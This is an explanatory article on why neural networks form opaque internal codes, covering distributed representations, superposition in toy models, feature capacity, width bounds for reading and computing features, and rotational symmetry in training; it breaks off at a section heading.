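# Black-box and white-box representations in machine learning: why deep networks form opaque internal codes, and what interpretability loses

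## What separates a readable representation from an opaque one?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through long lists of numbers. It computes these lists using millions or billions of other numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's shape and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. People therefore decide how the network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers have to study the trained network to find out what any particular number inside it stands for, and for most of them nobody knows.

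People call such a network a black box, and the phrase covers two different situations. Sometimes the insides are hidden. A company sells access to a model through a website, the customer types text and gets text back, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In other cases the insides are open to inspection and still make no sense. Anyone can download the weights of many current models and record every number they compute, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy and leaves the unintelligibility where it was. A black-box representation, in the sense used from here on, is a visible code that nobody can read, and a white-box representation is one whose parts a person can name and follow. (Engineers also speak of "white-box access" when they mean only that the weights are available. That guarantees no understanding at all.)

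### From input to activation

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, usually in two steps that Smolensky (1988) described in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection and adds up the results, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1. A unit with weights 1.5 and −1 gets the sum 2 and puts out 2. A neighbouring unit with weights −1 and 0.5 gets −1.5 and puts out 0. The layer's output is the list (2, 0), which the next layer takes as its input.

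That list is an activation, the vector of numbers that one layer produces for one input. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation, usually measured after the nonlinear function. Real layers have thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the activation is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. This geometric picture lets researchers talk about directions and angles inside a network.

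A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) apply the word to any concept that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the internal structure must both predict the concept and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. The stricter definition is useful because a number inside the network can track whether text is French even if no later layer uses it.

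The feature direction is the vector that the network adds to the activation when the feature is present. To read the feature back, one multiplies the activation by a reading vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. The reading vector need not be the same as the feature direction. Suppose the feature for French adds (1, 10) to a two-neuron activation and nothing else affects the first neuron. Then the vector (1, 0) reads French exactly, although it lies about 84 degrees away from the feature direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves more generally that the two vectors can be almost perpendicular. If both have lengths near 1, however, they must nearly coincide.

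### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986), and granted that it is easy to understand because the network's wiring mirrors the knowledge it holds. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Examining a single neuron reveals something definite about the input in a local representation but may reveal almost nothing in a distributed one.

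Hinton and colleagues favoured distributed codes despite their difficulties, partly because they generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units that represent chimpanzees. Many of those units also help represent gorillas, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. In a local code, the gorilla unit has its own connections, so training on chimpanzees leaves that estimate unchanged.

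Their other argument was about efficiency. Suppose *n* units record the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions, and each unit covers a zone of radius *r* that overlaps with others. The number of positions the code can distinguish along a line is then proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so larger zones make the whole code more accurate even though each unit alone is less informative. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. They noted that the scheme works only if few feature points are present at once, because many points within one zone cannot be told apart. Researchers now call this condition feature sparsity.

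They also warned that local codes can give an illusion of understanding. Even if a person wires a network by hand and labels every unit, the labels don't explain the computation when it depends on many units influencing each other.

In early demonstrations, the experimenter chose the patterns. In Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), the network learned them. It was trained on facts from two family trees of twelve people each, with each fact linking two people by a relationship. Each person had a separate input unit, so no two people looked more alike than any others, and the network had to develop its own internal patterns. It did this through back-propagation, the error-correcting procedure that still trains most networks. The resulting patterns made explicit some features that the facts only implied. Hinton used age to illustrate why such features help. If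 a unit is active for old people, the network can guess that an old woman's husband is also old, even when the woman is new to it. Distributed codes can therefore develop readable parts without anyone designing them.

Smolensky was less hopeful. In the 1988 article, Smolensky hypothesized that the concepts people use consciously correspond to complicated patterns over many units, and that a complete and precise description of the system is generally feasible only at the level of the units. A description in everyday concepts would therefore be incomplete or imprecise. The hypothesis was about human intuition, but it also fairly describes what pessimists about interpretability believe. Much current research is based on the hope that this view is too pessimistic.

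There is some hope of separating a network's activations into readable parts, because the patterns in them often combine by addition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) start from a rule that Smolensky formalised in 1990, which says that the representation of "A and B" is the representation of A plus that of B. They gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both, then compared the sum of the first two activations with the activation for the combined picture. They repeated this with photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten such examples, the sums resembled the combined activations more closely than a baseline would predict (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, so the result is only tentative support for the rule.

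### Composition and superposition

The word "distributed" has another ambiguity, which Olah (2023) tried to remove in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter. Olah borrowed an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural coding, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects, which can be encoded in at least three ways.

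| Code | Neurons needed | What one neuron stands for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one coloured shape, such as a red circle | every new combination needs a new neuron |
| Compositional | 8 | one colour or one shape | a red circle beside a blue square looks the same as a blue circle beside a red square |
| Dense | 4 | nothing in particular | a weighted sum of neurons cannot pick out most colours or shapes |

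The compositional code is distributed in the sense that each object activates two neurons, but each colour and each shape has its own neuron. Whether the code counts as local therefore depends on whether it is treated as a code for objects or for their features. Composition helps the reader, who needs only eight labels to understand sixteen objects, and the saving grows quickly as more properties are added.

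The dense code instead uses superposition, which stores more features than the layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which they can still be read. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. With *m* on-off neurons there are 2^*m* patterns. If features can occur in any combination, *m* of them use up every pattern, so *m* neurons hold at most *m* such features. The same neurons can hold up to 2^*m* features that never occur together, though recovering one then takes a nonlinear step. A code can mix composition and superposition when combinations are rare.

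On this account, the two advantages that the connectionists praised have different sources. Knowledge about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas because their patterns share components, which is composition. The overlapping zones reduce the number of units needed because each unit helps represent several things, which is much closer to superposition. A network does not automatically get the full benefit of both, and only composition also makes the representation readable.

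Olah's example also shows how a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from an activation, can mislead researchers. A probe trained to detect "red" in the local code will succeed by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red objects, even though the code has no feature for red, only features for red circles, red squares and so on. The probe's success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network treats red as a unit.

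### Two neurons and a rotation

Rotating a readable code leaves its geometry unchanged but can make the individual neurons hard to read. Olah mentions a rotated code as a third sense of "distributed" and sets it aside as trivial.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first neuron's value is *a*, the degree to which a text is French, and the second's is *b*, the degree to which it is about food. Rotating the activation by 45 degrees changes the first value to (*a* − *b*)/√2 and the second to (*a* + *b*)/√2.

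| Text | Original activation | Rotated activation |
|---|---|---|
| French, strength 3 | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| About food, strength 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

The second neuron now rises with French and with food, and the first rises with French and falls with food. A researcher who sees the second neuron at 2.12 cannot tell a French text of strength 3 from a text of strength 3 about food. Both neurons have become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. (The formal definition in Barez and colleagues is stricter. Both concepts must drive the neuron to large values, and interfering with the neuron must change the behaviour connected with each of them.)

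The rotation loses no information. Adding the two rotated values and dividing by √2 gives *a*; subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives *b*. For the last row, that gives 4.24/1.41 = 3 and 1.41/1.41 = 1. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so each can be read without interference from the other. The next layer's weights can include the reverse rotation, so that the network produces the same outputs as before. The two networks then behave identically and contain the same information, but only one has readable neurons. Opacity therefore depends on the coordinates the reader uses as well as on the network.

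With two neurons, a reader could find the correct angle by trying different ones. But in a layer of 4,096 neurons, a realistic width, a rotation has more than eight million free angles, and the reader has no list of features to look for.

The rotation makes no difference only if no later operation acts on the neurons one at a time. A ReLU does, and it would turn the −0.71 in the table into 0, leaving (0, 0.71). A text that is French at strength 0.5 and about food at strength 0.5 also rotates to (0, 0.71), so the layer could no longer tell the two texts apart. Where such a function operates, the individual neurons form what researchers call a privileged basis, and there is some reason for features to line up with them. But the transformer, the design behind current language models, also keeps a running total called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. No operation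 there singles out individual coordinates, so it would be a coincidence if they were readable.

The reader's choice of concepts can matter as much as the choice of axes. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained to continue records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes trained on the same network to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer. Some features may also fit no human concept, in which case a reader could find the right axes and still have no name for what they represent.

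### Concepts as directions

The rotation example assumed that each feature has one fixed direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. Its best-known early support came from word vectors, lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though a single direction stood for gender. But such patterns are inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of these analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

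Much depends on how far the claim reaches. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two versions. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. In the strong form, all or nearly all of them are. If the strong form held, one could write any activation *h* as approximately

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed feature direction and each α is the strength of that feature in the current input. A long enough dictionary of directions would then describe everything the layer represents.

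Smith reasonably considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since finding many directions does not show that there is nothing else to find. Researchers have since reported features with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Smith adds that a feature could be a direction and still mean nothing on its own. For instance, a network might use a counter to track its steps through an internal procedure, and the counter would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure.

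The problem with the weak form is instead that almost nothing could refute it. Finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict the claim that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the data used for the test. The Othello result supports them, since a small change in how the feature was defined turned an apparent failure into a near-perfect success.

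### Explaining afterwards or building it in

There are two broad ways to make an opaque code readable. In post-hoc interpretability, researchers train a network in the ordinary way and explain it afterwards. Searching for the angle that undoes the rotation is a small example. In interpretability by design, they train or structure the network from the start so that people can read its parts. Designers can constrain meaning by forcing every prediction through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand. They can also constrain structure, for example by setting most connections to zero, and then check which features the network has learned.

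Constraining a network during training may reduce its performance. Explaining it after training doesn't affect its performance, but the explanation may miss part of what the activation contains. Neither problem arises in the two-neuron example, but that can change when a layer holds more features than neurons, because no rotation can then give every feature its own neuron.

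## How does a network store more features than it has neurons?

A layer with *m* neurons can have at most *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if it holds more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap. Language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) using activations of a few thousand numbers, and they also need to represent things more complex than tokens.

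A network with more features to represent than neurons can drop the features that don't fit. It can also use superposition, which stores features along overlapping directions. The overlap causes some interference, meaning that other features introduce error when one feature is read. Whether superposition is worth the interference depends mostly on how often features occur together and on what kind of readout has to separate them.

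### A network small enough to inspect

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues invented some. Each input to their network is a list *f* of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with a probability that the experimenters choose, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions, fewer than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

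*h* = *Wf*

*f̂* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's direction, so *h* is a weighted sum of feature directions. Multiplying *h* by *Wᵀ* takes its dot product with each feature's direction. The model then adds a bias *b* to the results and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenters also choose.

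The first network received 20 features but had only 5 dimensions to store them in, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, at first by making the less important ones share dimensions. When features were rarer still, even the most important ones shared dimensions. A larger network, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, behaved similarly.

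A feature could therefore have its own dimension, share one, or not be represented at all. Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied how rare the features were and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The second feature had the dimension to itself when it was much more important than the first, and was not represented when it was much less important. When the features were closer in importance, they shared the dimension if they were rare enough. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and a calculation confirmed that the best arrangement switches abruptly. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath found that the two features' directions can also line up when both features are common and important, in which case the activation records only their sum.

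### Two features in one dimension

A simplified version of the smallest case, with two features stored in one number, shows why the ReLU matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), sets each feature to 1 with probability *p* and to 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The first feature gets the direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*).

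With *p* = 0.05, the possible inputs look like this:

| Features present | Share of inputs | *h* | ReLU readings | Best linear readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and −0.45 |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 and 0.55 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are present and collide, which happens with probability 0.05², or once in 400 inputs. Its mean squared error on each feature is 0.0025, while the variance of each feature is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the decoder leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained. In general the unexplained share is *p*/(1 − *p*), which shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

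The best linear decoder predicts each feature as 0.05 plus or minus half of *h*. This leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, because half of the variation in *h* comes from the other feature. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because one active feature is enough to distort the estimate of the other. The total loss is the same as if the network had stored one feature perfectly and always guessed the average for the other. A linear decoder therefore gains nothing from this kind of sharing, which fits the behaviour of the network without a ReLU.

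Sharing must also produce less error than dropping a feature. If the network stores the first feature exactly and always reads the second as absent, its expected squared error is *p*, or 0.05. Sharing with the ReLU decoder gives an error of 2*p*², or 0.005, a tenth as much, and the error is lower whenever *p* is below ½. A fairer comparison is with a network that guesses the average for the dropped feature, in which case sharing gives less error when *p* is below ⅓.

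A linear probe could mislead researchers in this example. It would explain only half the variance of either feature, which might suggest that the network represents both badly, even though a slightly different readout recovers them almost perfectly.

### Five features in a pentagon

In two dimensions, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −½. A single active feature therefore causes only negative interference with the other two, which the ReLU removes. But if all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are present.

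*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours. If the three features are red, green and blue, a dark red and a medium salmon produce identical activations, because the salmon is the same red plus equal amounts of all three. If each colour can mix at most two of the three, every activation corresponds to one colour.

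Five features are harder to fit. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.309. The remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. Suppose the first feature is present at strength 1, the others are absent, and for the moment all directions have length 1:

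| Feature | Angle from the first | Raw reading | After a ReLU | After a bias of −0.309 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.691 |
| Two neighbours | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Two others | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the squared overlaps measures the interference. Each feature contributes 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5, so the pentagon's total is 7.5. Shi and colleagues note that the total for *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions can never be below *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*, which is also 7.5 here, so no other arrangement would interfere less. The ReLU alone removes 1.31 of the 1.5 per feature, and the negative bias removes the remaining 0.19.

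The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.691. The network can compensate by lengthening all five directions, but this also increases the interference and so requires a more negative bias. With a length of about 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the first feature's reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours' readings are 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their trained networks, which combined a slight negative bias with directions longer than 1.

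These settings are exact only for a feature at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 reads as 0.28, and anything weaker than about 0.31 reads as absent. The errors are worse when features occur together. If the first and third features are both present, each pushes the other's reading below zero, so both read as absent. The second feature lies between them and gets interference from both, so it reads as 0.45 even when it is absent. With each feature present 5% of the time, two or more occur together in about 2.3% of inputs.

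The five features in the pentagon share two dimensions, so each has, in a sense, two fifths of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues measured this fraction for each feature in a network trained with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The features clustered at ½ (opposite pairs), ⅔ (triangles), ¾ (tetrahedra) and ⅖ (pentagons). The arrangements change when the features are unequal. If one of the five features in a pentagon becomes rare enough, the network drops it and the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues warned that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their model.

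### When it pays to share

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues treat these fractions as a budget. If *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature's overlap with itself. The capacity is 1 when nothing overlaps the feature and falls as overlaps grow. All the capacities together cannot exceed *m*. The best allocation then follows a rule familiar from economics: give each feature more capacity until a little extra would reduce the loss equally everywhere. Features share dimensions when the returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension is worth more than the second. If the returns increase instead, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

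They found the dividing line exactly for a model in which a few neurons have to imitate a larger set. The target is a weighted sum of squares, *v*₁*x*₁² + *v*₂*x*₂² + …, where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and each neuron squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is then

(*k* − 1) Σᵢ(|*w*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

The first part is the loss from giving real features the wrong weight, and the second is the loss from interference. The number *k* is the kurtosis, here the average of *x*⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. As *k* rises, interference matters less by comparison.

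Features share dimensions only when the kurtosis *k* is above 3. They then share if their importance lies between 2λ/(*k* − 1) and λ, where λ is a cut-off that depends on how many features must fit in the space. More important features get a full dimension each, and less important ones get none. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, the *m* most important features get one dimension each.

A feature that is usually 0, but with probability *p* takes a value of fixed size that is equally likely to be positive or negative, has a kurtosis of 1/*p*. Sharing requires a kurtosis above 3, so it becomes possible when the feature is present less than a third of the time. At *p* = 0.05 the kurtosis is 20, and sharing occurs between about 11% and 100% of the cut-off. The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic model and may not hold in others. In this model, the shared features also form one large interfering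 group instead of small polygons.

### How wide the layer has to be

Real inputs contain many features at once, and their interference adds up. Below, *k* is the largest number of features present in one input, *n* is still the number of features stored, and *m* is still the width of the layer.

A layer of *m* neurons can store features as nearly perpendicular directions, and when *m* is large, the number of such directions grows exponentially with *m*. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, which is 0.016 in a layer of 4,096 neurons. The number of features active at once is a tighter limit than the number stored. If *k* active features each add an error of 1/√*m* to the reading of another feature, and the errors all have the same sign, the total error is *k*/√*m*. Keeping it below a tolerance ε requires about *k*²/ε² neurons.

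A better choice of directions can't avoid this nearly quadratic growth. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough for a single linear reader to recover every combination of up to *k* features. It also proves that the width must grow at least as fast as (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*), even if the reading vectors differ from the feature directions.

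The proof starts with a table of how strongly each reading vector responds to each feature direction. Ideally the table has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the vectors have only *m* coordinates, the table has rank at most *m*, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have sizeable off-diagonal entries. By a counting argument, some row has at least 2*k* such entries, at least *k* of which have the same sign. If those *k* features occur together, the error in the reading exceeds the tolerance.

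Adding a bias and a ReLU does not lower this limit, which applies when the network must answer correctly for every combination of features, including those that collide. The ReLU improved the average result in the examples above, where inputs rarely contained a collision.

Linear readers also perform much better on average than in the worst case. When interfering features point in random directions, most of the error cancels, and the total grows like √*k* instead of *k*. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this cancellation to show that, with random feature directions, a width proportional to *k* log *n* suffices with high probability for any one set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for features that are either on or off. With a suitable negative bias, the ReLU decoder can identify the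 active features when about *m*/log *n* of them are on at random, but it can handle only about √*m* if it must succeed in every case.

| Reader | Inputs it must handle | Width grows as | Effect of doubling *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear reader | every combination | *k*² log *n* | about 4 times the width |
| One linear reader | a given combination, with high probability | *k* log *n* | 2 times |
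| Sparse optimisation | every combination | *k* log(*n*/*k*) | slightly under 2 times |

The proofs for linear readers give explicit constants, so we can calculate widths for an example. Suppose a layer stores a million features, 50 are present at once, and each reading must be within 0.5 of the true value. If a 1% chance of failure is acceptable, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 7,600 without noise, close to the width of some large language models. The construction that covers every combination uses a width of about 645,000. Neither figure is a minimum, but the gap is large enough to matter. The guarantee for every combination is the relevant one if someone might choose inputs to cause errors.

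The last row of the table covers a different method, sparse optimisation, which finds the feature list with the smallest total strength among all those that would produce the observed activation. This recovers every sparse combination exactly if the feature directions keep such combinations well apart, as suitable random directions do. But it requires solving a new problem for each input, which the next layer of a network cannot do in a single step. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle run iterative procedures of this kind. If they do so in practice, they could pack features too densely for a linear tool to recover.

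### Why computing costs more than storing

Besides reading back features that earlier layers stored, a network has to compute new features from them. For instance, it might combine "this text is French" and "this text is about food" into "this is a French text about food", which is a logical AND. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a network needs to compute *N* such features when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

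Storing *N* yes-or-no features, with only a few present at once, takes a width proportional to log *N*. Computing them takes at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons, because the weights have to specify what the network computes. Suppose one design must be able to compute any ordered list of *N* ANDs, given the right weights. Even if the lists differ only in their order, there are *N*! of them, so the weights need log₂(*N*!) bits, or roughly *N* log *N*, to single one out. A layer of *m* neurons reading from another of the same size has *m*² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, *m*² has to be at least about *N* log *N*.

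For a million features, log₂(*N*!) is about 18.5 million, so a network with one such layer and one bit per weight would need some 4,300 neurons to compute them. Storing them would take only some multiple of log₂ *N*, which is about 20. Conversely, *m* neurons can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* features. The exponential figures for storage are therefore a poor guide to how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a better guide, and that engineers can compress a network only so far before it loses some of what it computes.

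They also constructed a network that comes close to their limit. It computes the exact ANDs when at most two input features are present, and errors don't build up when such networks are chained.

The limit applies to a design that must handle any list, and a design for a single fixed task can need fewer neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show how to compute the AND of every pair among *n* features with about *n*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a thousand features, that means 499,500 pairs and about 100 neurons before those factors are included. Because the network always computes every pair, its weights don't need to record which pairs to compute. In one version, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are present.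 To read the result for a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both features. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor for one of these constructions is about 25 billion at a million features, so the theorem offers no practical estimate of how many neurons are needed.

Constructions show what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. Elhage and colleagues did train a small network to compute the absolute values of more features than it had dimensions, and traced how several neurons worked together on one output. A more ambitious example turned out to be misleading. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and got a lower loss than a network that handles 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation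 in Superposition* (2026) found that this advantage came from the training target, which accidentally mixed the features together, and that it disappeared when the mixing was removed.

Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who used a clean target and varied how training counts errors. With squared errors, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With fourth powers, which penalise one large error more than several small ones, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. The outputs were somewhat too weak, but swapping the neurons' activity patterns moved the result from one feature to another, as expected under the proposed code. Rare features alone were therefore not enough to make this network compute in superposition, because the loss also had to penalise it heavily for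 ignoring any of them.

### Loss and width in language models

A language model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, and superposition may be part of the reason. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the toy model to control the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. Reversing this rule keeps the directions of even rare features near length 1.

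With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and dropped the rest, and its loss matched the total frequency of the dropped features. How fast that loss falls with the width *m* depends on the data. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1). With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between the features' directions. The average squared overlap between random directions in *m* dimensions is 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy model, this held for many frequency patterns and failed only when frequencies fell off very steeply. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

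They then looked at four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token. The squared overlaps between its rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. They also fitted the models' loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a*, and found *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. From the published results for DeepMind's earlier Chinchilla models, they inferred *a* = 0.88 ± 0.06. With *a* = 0.91, doubling the width divides the second term by 1.88, where the theory predicts 2.

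The agreement is good but indirect. Liu and colleagues could measure only the head, not the features inside the network that interpretability researchers most want to read. A head with more tokens than dimensions must have overlapping rows regardless of training. The wider models were also deeper, so the exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues suppose that the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate, but they did not model the transformer layers. A direct test would be to vary the interference in a language model at fixed width and measure whether the loss changes with it.

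### From toy models to large ones

Superposition is established in toy models, where the experimenters know every feature, can look up its direction, and can check how well the network recovers it. They have shown that ordinary training produces overlapping directions and that the overlap is worthwhile when features are rare.

Large language models plausibly store many more features than they have dimensions, throughout their layers, but this is still a hypothesis. Adler and Shavit cite a study that identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The study's researchers thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Their count depends on sparse autoencoders, small networks used to find candidate features, and it doesn't show how many features the model can recover from a single activation with a known error.

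Real features can also be correlated, unlike the invented ones in most toy experiments. "Christmas" and "December", for example, tend to appear together. Vompa notes that their directions can overlap in a way that helps the network, since each makes the other more likely. The overlap becomes a problem in a text about Christmas in July. Theories that treat all interference as noise will be wrong about such cases, and nobody knows how many features in a large model overlap this way.

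In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the neurons run on each input, so giving rare features their own neurons need not add much computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in such models. This prediction should be testable, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of it. Polysemantic neurons prompted much of the theory of superposition, but their presence does not establish that a network uses it, because they also appear in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

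## Why do opaque codes appear even when a network has room to spare?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. Hidden activations affect the loss only through those outputs. Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same loss, even if one has a neuron for every feature and the other has no neuron anyone can interpret. A wide enough layer makes the readable network possible, but the loss does not favor it.

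### Rotations that leave the loss unchanged

In the earlier two-neuron example, a rotation hid the features without destroying them. The same thing works at any width. Suppose one layer computes *h* = *Wx* and the next computes *y* = *Vh*, with no nonlinear function between them. Let *R* be any rotation of *h*, and let *Rᵀ* be the reverse rotation, so that *RᵀR* leaves every vector as it was. Now replace *W* with *RW* and *V* with *VRᵀ*:

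*y* = (*VRᵀ*)(*RW*)*x* = *V*(*RᵀR*)*Wx* = *VWx*

The activation has changed from *h* to *Rh*, but the output is the same for every possible input, so the two networks have the same loss on any dataset.

Stretching the activation also leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the next layer shrinks it back. Weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, discourages uneven stretching. But a rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so weight decay doesn't favor one angle over another.

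Plain gradient descent doesn't favor any particular rotation of the features. If two training runs start from rotated copies of the same weights, their gradients differ by the same rotation, so the networks remain rotated copies after every step. Engineers usually draw the starting weights independently from a normal distribution, which makes every rotation of them equally likely. The final angle of the features therefore depends on chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that it is meaningless to call the coordinates neurons in a space with no preferred directions. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions instead of counting polysemantic neurons, because a rotation can make neurons polysemantic even when the features don't interfere.

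A ReLU between the two layers breaks the symmetry, as the two-neuron example showed. Only two kinds of change still cancel out, and neither makes a neuron harder to read. The first is reordering the neurons. The second is multiplying a neuron's output by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

The training procedure can break the symmetry too. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so the first step depends only on the sign of each gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1) for the two weights that lead from one input to two neurons, Adam changes them in the proportions (1, 1). In a copy rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again changes the weights in the proportions (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which changes only the first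 weight, so after one step the two runs are no longer rotated copies of each other.

So the axes can influence training even in a part of the network without nonlinear functions, such as the residual stream, but this does not guarantee readable neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* points out that a network can still represent features as combinations of neurons when the architecture singles the neurons out.

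### Two features on one neuron by chance

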